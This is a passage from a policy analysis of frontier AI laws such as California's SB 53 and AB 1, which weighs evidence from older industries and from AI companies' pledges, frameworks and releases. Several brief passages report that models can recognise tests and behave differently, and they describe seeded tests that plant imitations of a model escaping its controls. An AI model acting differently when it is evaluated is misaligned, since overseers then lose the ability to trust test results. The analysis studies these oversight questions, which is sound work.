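In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It also provides for emergency shutdowns and a new state centre for frontier AI. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, though he expects its authors to fix some technical problems.

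A legal right of access would answer the objection that a company can shut out its assessors. It would not increase the number of qualified assessors or weaken their social ties to the people they assess, and redaction would still cause conflict. Congress could also block the plan by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from requiring outside audits for catastrophic risk.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes much further. It would cap the share of computing power that developers can spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using new models for AI research. To enforce the cap, an inspector would need to know what a company's chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues include that kind of tracking in AAL-3, which they thought might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

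## What safety and disclosure rules achieved in other industries

Proposals such as AB 1 assume that outside checks make companies safer. Older industries offer a way to test this, because they have used codes, disclosure, inspections and audits for decades against countable harms such as injuries and toxic emissions. It is hard to know what would have happened without a rule, so many of the better studies compare firms that the rule covered with similar firms that it did not. If injuries fall by 20% in the covered firms and by 12% in the others, the researchers attribute the eight-point difference to the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the wrong answer if something else affected one group more than the other at the same time.

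### A voluntary code without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, mainly because of the Bhopal accident in India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

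King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similarly sized plants in the same line of business. Companies that joined already polluted more than their peers, and afterwards they improved no faster, or more slowly in some of the calculations. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even though non-members had matched it.

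The main weakness is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and found a worse result, with members' plants polluting 15.9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members. Their correction relies on factors that should affect pollution only by making a company more likely to join, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

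The code may have done better on accidents. Estimates range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One explanation is that an explosion is very expensive for the company itself, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI code should work better against theft of a company's models than against misuse by its customers.

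From 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification, as many critics had wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018). Certifiers examined management systems, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an AI developer has the same limitation because it also certifies a management system.

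The nuclear industry's code seems to have worked better, although the evidence is a case study, not a comparison of plants. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection institute, backed by a powerful public regulator. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Disclosure to investors, diners and customers

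In 2010 Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The same information was already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure the effect of putting known facts in front of investors. Compared with other mines, those covered by the rule had 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries. They also became less productive, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue.

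When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. But Congress had passed the rule after a disaster that killed 29 miners, and public anger might have pushed the big registered companies to improve anyway. Christensen and colleagues found no similar gap after a 2006 law that followed other mining disasters and applied to every mine, which makes public anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Mines also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in recorded injuries could be under-reporting.

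Restaurant hygiene grades were long the model case for disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Diners also began to respond to the results, and a restaurant with an A now earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar illnesses fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

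Later evidence casts doubt on whether the grade cards reduced illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that southern California had a salmonella outbreak a few years before the cards were introduced. Admissions were already falling as the outbreak faded. Around the time of the change, they fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found an "effect" there too.

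Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, so the outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading, and people had cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

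Data breach laws are closer to AI incident reporting. American states began requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been lost or stolen, so that customers could protect themselves and companies would have a reason to improve security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different dates on which states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share the paper gives, that is only about 2% of all identity theft.

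The data come from victims who complained to a federal agency, and many victims never do. Counting breaches instead would be worse, as Romanosky and colleagues explain, because companies disclose more of them once a law requires it, so a successful law can appear to cause more breaches. *Do US state breach notification laws decrease firm data breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, which might partly reflect this problem. It also found no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term, which is harder to attribute to increased disclosure.

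Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that requiring companies only to tell customers about breaches had little effect on reports of identity theft, while requiring them to notify a state regulator cut reports by about 10%. Laws that covered low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. People may stop paying attention after too many trivial warnings, though the extra warnings may also have prompted more victims to report the theft.

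### Inspections and independent auditors

The evidence for inspections is stronger because some regulators have chosen which workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of sales or jobs.

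Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a larger test with a weaker result, a federal lottery that covered 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over about four years. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others.

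*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each inspection in the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 3% figure deserves more weight than its size suggests, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. Inspections look cheap on either estimate. Each cost the government about $3,400 and, on the more cautious estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which works out at $4,250 per injury avoided, before counting what employers spent on improvements.

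Private auditors have a conflict of interest, because the company they inspect is usually their customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission pollution audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

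The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The plants had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the state regulator could shut them down.

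### A checklist and a near-miss system

The surgical safety checklist shows that a measure's results can depend heavily on how people introduce it. The checklist has an operating team confirm basics such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals could account for some of the change.

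Surgical checklists showed much less benefit when Ontario introduced them across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but they rule out a halving. Hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but staff can tick every box without having the conversations the checklist is meant to prompt. An AI developer could likewise complete a required risk assessment without seriously examining the risks.

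The American system for reporting aviation near misses grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports and removed the names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

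Pilots and others have since filed about two million reports, and aviation has become far safer. Nobody can say how much of that is due to the reports. The system covered the whole country from the start, which left no comparison group, and airlines were also installing devices that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety, because it rises both when flying gets more dangerous and when pilots trust the system more. Crash counts are also hard to interpret because crashes are so rare. If the true average is four a year, about 24% of years will have two or fewer by chance.

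### What the successful measures had in common

The measures that worked seem to differ from those that didn't in three ways: someone could act on the information, companies could not easily manipulate the figures, and the checker did not depend on the company.

| Measure | Who could act | How a company could game it | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | A trade association that avoided penalties | Grade itself generously | The company | No better on pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
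| Mine safety records | Investors and the mine regulator | Under-report injuries | Government inspectors | 13% fewer injuries |
| Restaurant grades | Diners and the county | Benefit from a lenient inspector | County inspectors | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| Breach notices | Customers, and regulators in some states | Decide that a breach need not be reported | Often nobody | From 10% less identity theft to 4% more |
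| Workplace inspections | A regulator that can fine | Tidy up for the visit | Government inspectors | 3–9% fewer injuries |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | A regulator that can close plants | Very little, given the repeat measurements | Randomly assigned auditors | Lower pollution |

This pattern comes from interpreting a few cases after their results were known, and other differences between the cases could explain it. The effects are also modest. If AI rules worked as well as the mining disclosures, they would cut a 1% annual chance of catastrophe to 0.87%. Even that comparison is generous, since researchers could measure these effects only because the harms were common. Aviation and nuclear power are the closest parallels to catastrophic AI risk, but the effects of their reporting systems and codes are the hardest to measure.

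### Who could act on AI disclosures

Information helps most when people see it as they make a decision. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review site Yelp in which showing San Francisco's hygiene scores online cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. A system card hundreds of pages long is more like the government website that few mining investors read.

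A short standard label might help AI customers avoid a model that invents facts. It would do much less to reduce the risk of biological weapons, because the likely victims are not the people choosing the model. Investors can play the role they played in mining only where a developer's safety record affects its value.

That leaves governments, and Kesari's results suggest that telling a regulator does more than telling the public. The EU meets this condition fairly well on paper because its AI Office can order changes, but California meets it only weakly because the office that receives incident reports can't order changes. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches also supports letting developers report minor AI incidents as counts rather than individually.

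### Whether AI figures are hard to game

Hospital admissions are harder to manipulate than inspection scores. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. San Diego's grades became inflated, and New York's inspectors scored so inconsistently that a grade was a poor measure of a restaurant's cleanliness.

Frontier AI meets this condition less well than the other two. Developers mostly choose their own tests, prompts and pass marks, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. Bommasani and colleagues concede that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Gujarat's pollution limits gave auditors an agreed quantity to measure, and the researchers could catch a false reading by measuring again. There is no comparable unit for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

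Some AI figures are more reliable, such as the time an outside team needs to get past a model's safeguards. The team would have to keep changing its methods, or companies would learn to block the known attacks and little else. Incident counts are less reliable because, like breach counts, they also rise when reporting improves.

### Whether AI's checkers are independent

Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Some assessors refuse payment from the developer, which removes one of the pressures that Gujarat's original auditors faced, but they still depend on the developer for access. A law that required audits but let each developer choose and pay its auditor would recreate the system under which auditors passed most of Gujarat's polluting plants.

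The Gujarat remedy could be applied to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign auditors at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. Random assignment achieves less when only a few organisations can do the work, because a developer will soon meet the same auditor again. Repeat testing is less affected by this problem and would also catch honest mistakes. But developers would have to give a second outside team access to their most sensitive systems, which they are likely to resist on security grounds.

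## Whether the measures have changed conduct or reduced harm from frontier AI

Nobody has yet run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI developers. Researchers have mostly compared what companies promised with what they published, which provides some evidence about conduct but much less evidence that changes in conduct made anyone safer. One reason is that the worst harms are so rare that the effect of even a very good rule might take decades to appear in the statistics.

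### What companies did about their White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text, and applied them to 16 companies. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

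The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, came last with 13%. The scores varied even more between pledges.

| Pledge | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
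| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

(The paper's results section gives 22.9% for model weights. That can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds, which would cap the average at about 21%.)

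All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. They scored worst on security, which costs money and which customers rarely see. The security scores may be too low, because a company that protects its model weights well may have good reasons not to describe how, and apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undercut it.

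A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The seven companies that signed that month averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better. The same selection problem affected research on the chemical industry's code.

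### What happened to the frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a set date. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and twelve of the 20 published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the companies without a frontier safety framework included all three Chinese signatories, but most were not Chinese.

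Most of the twelve developers published their frameworks after the summit, so the pledge probably prompted several of them. The laws seem to have added none, since *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026. This is weak evidence against the laws, because SB 53 requires frameworks only from very large developers, most of which already had one.

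The laws changed the frameworks that companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic also began a separate compliance framework in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. According to Zhu, its promise to justify any material update within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. Anthropic probably would not have written that promise without the law.

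A framework can become fuller without becoming stricter. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, when Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions, it also removed the figure "2x" from its description of how much faster AI research would have to become to cross a threshold.

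The 75% figure, which suggests a steady retreat, leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber weakened ones, by about 250 to 230. Neither count measures strictness well, because each gives the loss of a promise to pause the same weight as a new promise to keep a record.

Zhu checked whether readers could learn about these changes from the company's account of the revision. In revisions finished before 2026, the accounts did not clearly identify 60% of material changes. For later revisions the figure was 67%, even though SB 53 now requires a justification for material changes. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. These comparisons rest on three earlier revisions and five later ones, from a different mix of companies, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from them. Language models did much of the coding,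 including Anthropic's Claude models on Anthropic's own policy, and no second person coded the changes independently.

No study appears to have separated the effect of SB 53 or the Code of Practice from what would have happened without them. Both arrived while models were rapidly getting better at hacking, which gave companies their own reasons to revise their policies. A later study could at least use *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) as a baseline. *Unmitigated?* searched documents that 200 of the world's largest listed companies had published by early 2026 for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out some leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and whether a company mentions a risk does not show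 whether it manages that risk.

### When a framework affected a release

Frameworks seem to work best when the required response is an extra safeguard. The clearest example is the biological safeguards that several developers added in 2025, following policies they had already set for cases where they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. They might have added some of the same filters for fear of lawsuits, but probably not on the same schedule.

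Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview looks at first like a stronger example. Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, so in April Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. There were about 150 of these organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public about nine weeks later, and South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported the launch in June.

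Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that an open release would have given attackers previously unknown exploits for essentially all the world's software. If that is even partly right, Anthropic's decision to restrict the release may have prevented a great deal of harm. But the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had little to do with it. Anthropic stated in the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had concluded in its assessment under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low.

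Commentators on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what this meant. In *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*, one reading is that the framework failed to control the release, and another is that Mythos posed a specific danger that the policy was not meant to catch. Either way, the policy did not cause the restriction. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* adds that the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its risk assessment, and that Anthropic was late in doing so.

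The American government then restricted frontier models more forcefully than any framework had. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Because the department acted against Fable 5 under export-control rules rather than a frontier AI safety law, the episode is not evidence that disclosure laws work. It does show that a government with the legal power to stop a release can do so quickly.

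Frameworks have worked less well when they required developers to stop. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and xAI dropped its draft cyber thresholds after a model exceeded them. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra is a partial exception, though the company restarted its largest training run before deciding whether the model was Critical. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause in principle, but none offered to stop first, and each wanted other leading developers to stop at the same time.

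This pattern makes commercial sense. A filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers, while an indefinite delay could make a company lose its place among the leading developers.

### What the records of misuse can show

Some developers publish threat reports on misuse they have caught, as OpenAI does regularly. Bengio and colleagues rely on company analyses of this kind for their evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. The reports show that monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much misuse there is. If a company shuts down 20 criminal operations one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. The reports also leave out misuse by people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

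Public incident databases cover more companies but depend on what journalists notice. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much this matters using self-driving cars, one of the few kinds of AI with a reliable official count. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which people compile largely from the news.

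The monthly counts in the two records were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage barely raised the correlation. Using the database to judge whether driverless cars were getting safer would therefore have been little better than guessing.

The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though this could be due to chance. Frontier AI has no public equivalent of mileage. If people use a model for twice as many tasks and a safeguard halves the risk per task, the number of incidents stays the same, so the count alone would not show that the safeguard had worked.

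Security organisations also keep lists of software flaws that attackers have exploited. These come closer to measuring harm than test scores do, because each entry reflects a real attack. But an entry rarely shows whether AI helped the attacker. A rise in new entries after Fable 5's release could come from that model, from open-weight models catching up, or from defenders getting better at noticing attacks. No change could mean that AI had helped attackers and defenders equally.

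### Misusers who go elsewhere

None of these records measures displacement, in which a person refused by one model turns to a less guarded one. Suppose a company's safeguards block 1,000 frauds in a year that would otherwise have succeeded. If 60% of the fraudsters switch to another model, and 80% of those who switch then succeed, the number of frauds prevented is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 520

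If every blocked fraudster switches to another model that works just as well, the safeguards prevent no fraud. The company could truthfully report 1,000 blocked frauds whether or not they switch.

No public data seem to track misusers from one model to another. The nearest evidence is an analysis, in the same study by Abraham and colleagues, of 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 involving deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that imitate real people). The study adjusted the counts for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. The adjusted figure fell significantly after TikTok introduced a new policy in August 2020, but not after later, broader measures such as the Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act.

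Abraham and colleagues conclude that a rule can work if it applies to a platform that many people have to use, but not if thousands of anonymous users already have the software. This is plausible and fits what happens to safeguards once a model's weights are public, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. The database recorded almost no deepfake incidents before 2023, so the fall in 2020 rests on very few cases. The EU AI Act had also barely begun to apply by the end of the period.

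Developers could study displacement directly if they shared information about the misuse they see. If one company tightened its filter on requests for ransomware, for example, the others could check whether they then received more such requests. Seven of the 16 companies in the White House study belonged to a forum that shared information on risks, so a channel for this already exists. Developers would still not see misuse of open-weight models.

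### Why a fall in harm is hard to prove

Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how effective current risk management is. There is still limited systematic data on how common and severe misuse is, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and evidence about risks emerges more slowly than new abilities do. Their report was published in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for only a month, but the problems it describes remain.

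Even with perfect records, serious AI incidents may be too rare to show quickly whether a rule has worked. Suppose a new rule halves the average number of serious incidents from two a year to one. There is still a 39% chance that the first year under the rule will have at least as many incidents as the year before it.

Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time if the rule did nothing (5% significance) and detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). If the rule did nothing, half of all incidents should fall in the years before it and half in an equal number of years after it. If it halved the rate, two-thirds should fall before it. The number of incidents needed to tell two-thirds from a half is:

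*n* = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Three incidents occur on average across one year before the rule and one year after, so collecting 68 takes about 23 years before the rule and 23 after.

| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed | Years needed on each side, at 2 a year before the rule | At 20 a year | At 200 a year |
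|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 23 | 2.3 | 0.23 (12 weeks) |
| 20% | About 630 | 175 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 13% | About 1,620 | 430 | 43 | 4.3 |

The last row uses the fall in injuries that followed the mining disclosures. If an AI rule worked equally well on an event that happens twice a year, detecting the effect would require roughly four centuries of data from before the rule and another four from after it.

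The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, which is unrealistic when frontier AI's abilities grow within months. A catastrophe that might happen once a century is too rare to study by counting outcomes, so researchers have to rely on evidence about the steps that lead to one.

### Ways to learn sooner

As the table suggests, one remedy is to count something more common, such as near misses. If these happen 200 times a year and a rule halves them, a few months of data would be enough to detect the change. Researchers would have to assume that near misses and disasters have similar causes. A new reporting duty would also increase the number of reports, as with data breaches. Researchers could avoid much of that problem by checking a random sample of companies' internal logs, using the same definition of a near miss before and after the rule.

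Staggered start dates would allow the kind of comparison that researchers made for data breach laws, while a single date would not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of AI coding tools inside one company, compared programmers who had just begun using AI with colleagues whose use had not changed. It couldn't isolate the effect of the company's order to double output, because the order applied to everyone from the same date.

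New York's and Illinois's AI laws start a year after California's, but a developer usually sells the same model in all three states. A change made for California therefore also reaches the other two, which leaves no unaffected group to compare with California.

Comparing companies or models would work better than comparing states. California's framework duty applies to developers once their revenue passes $500 million, which happens in different years, so researchers could check whether their conduct changes at that point. In the EU, models released before August 2025 have two more years to comply, so researchers could compare how a developer treats its older and newer models. With so few developers, either comparison could detect only a large effect. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides their legal status.

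There are too few companies to randomise audits by company, but audits could be randomised by claim. Suppose twelve developers each make 20 checkable claims in their system cards, 240 in all. A regulator picks half of the claims at random and tells the developers that auditors will verify those before publication. Later, a separate team checks all 240. If audits cut the share of wrong claims from 30% to 15%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided errors within a company are roughly independent. The main risk is that developers might take more care with every claim, which would benefit readers but make the audits look less effective than they were.

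Seeded tests would give the quickest answers about monitoring. An outside team secretly plants harmless imitations of misuse or of a model escaping its controls, then counts how many the company catches. The team knows the total because it planted the events, whereas the total for real misuse is unknown. If a new rule raised the share caught from 75% to 90%, planting 100 events before the rule and 100 after would usually be enough to detect the change. A company could run that many in a few weeks.

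A seeded test should check how staff respond to alerts as well as whether the software raises them. At OpenAI in June 2026, an alert led staff to the right hacking test, but they let it continue. A test that counted only alerts would have recorded that as a success. Seeded tests can show whether a safeguard works at all, but even a perfect score wouldn't prove that harm had fallen, because real attackers may behave differently from planted ones.

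### Do they do little, or do they already matter?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without crediting the measures. Companies kept the pledges that suited them and neglected those that were expensive and hard to see. Four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause when those promises began to constrain them. The most important restriction on a release came from a company's own judgement, and the most forceful came from export-control rules. Where safeguards did improve, people determined to misuse AI could often use other systems.

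Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that disclosure may become less useful as AI improves. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from software that helps American judges with sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing software is a simple statistical model, so a court could understand it if the maker revealed how it worked. A frontier model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and publishing the results doesn't fix that, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on companies' test results. But the comparison relies on one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the most capable systems may simply have had the weakest institutions overseeing them.

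Defenders can reply that the sceptic asks for the wrong kind of proof, because a rule that cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would be extremely valuable but make no visible difference to the accident record. They can point instead to the several developers that added biological safeguards when their own tests triggered them, and to the best safeguards, which now take experts hours to defeat instead of minutes. The decision to restrict Mythos also depended on Anthropic having tested the model thoroughly before selling it. Safety frameworks helped to establish that habit, although Anthropic's own framework didn't require the restriction.

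The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* also argues in favour of SB 53 that part of its purpose is to generate evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have already copied much of SB 53. On this view, it is too early to fault the law for not reducing harm in its first year. That defence is fair for now, but it means the law should be judged by the evidence it produces. If California's first yearly summaries contain little more than a count of incidents, the law will have created a lot of paperwork without producing much evidence.

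The sceptic is more convincing about promises to stop, and the defender about added safeguards. They still disagree, mostly about what companies would have done anyway. A developer that wants to sell to banks and hospitals has good reasons to filter dangerous requests without any law, but much weaker reasons to protect the public from a model it uses only internally. Researchers looking for effects of the new rules should therefore start with internal use. In mid-2026, OpenAI was the only company the Future of Life Institute found to have disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI's outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.
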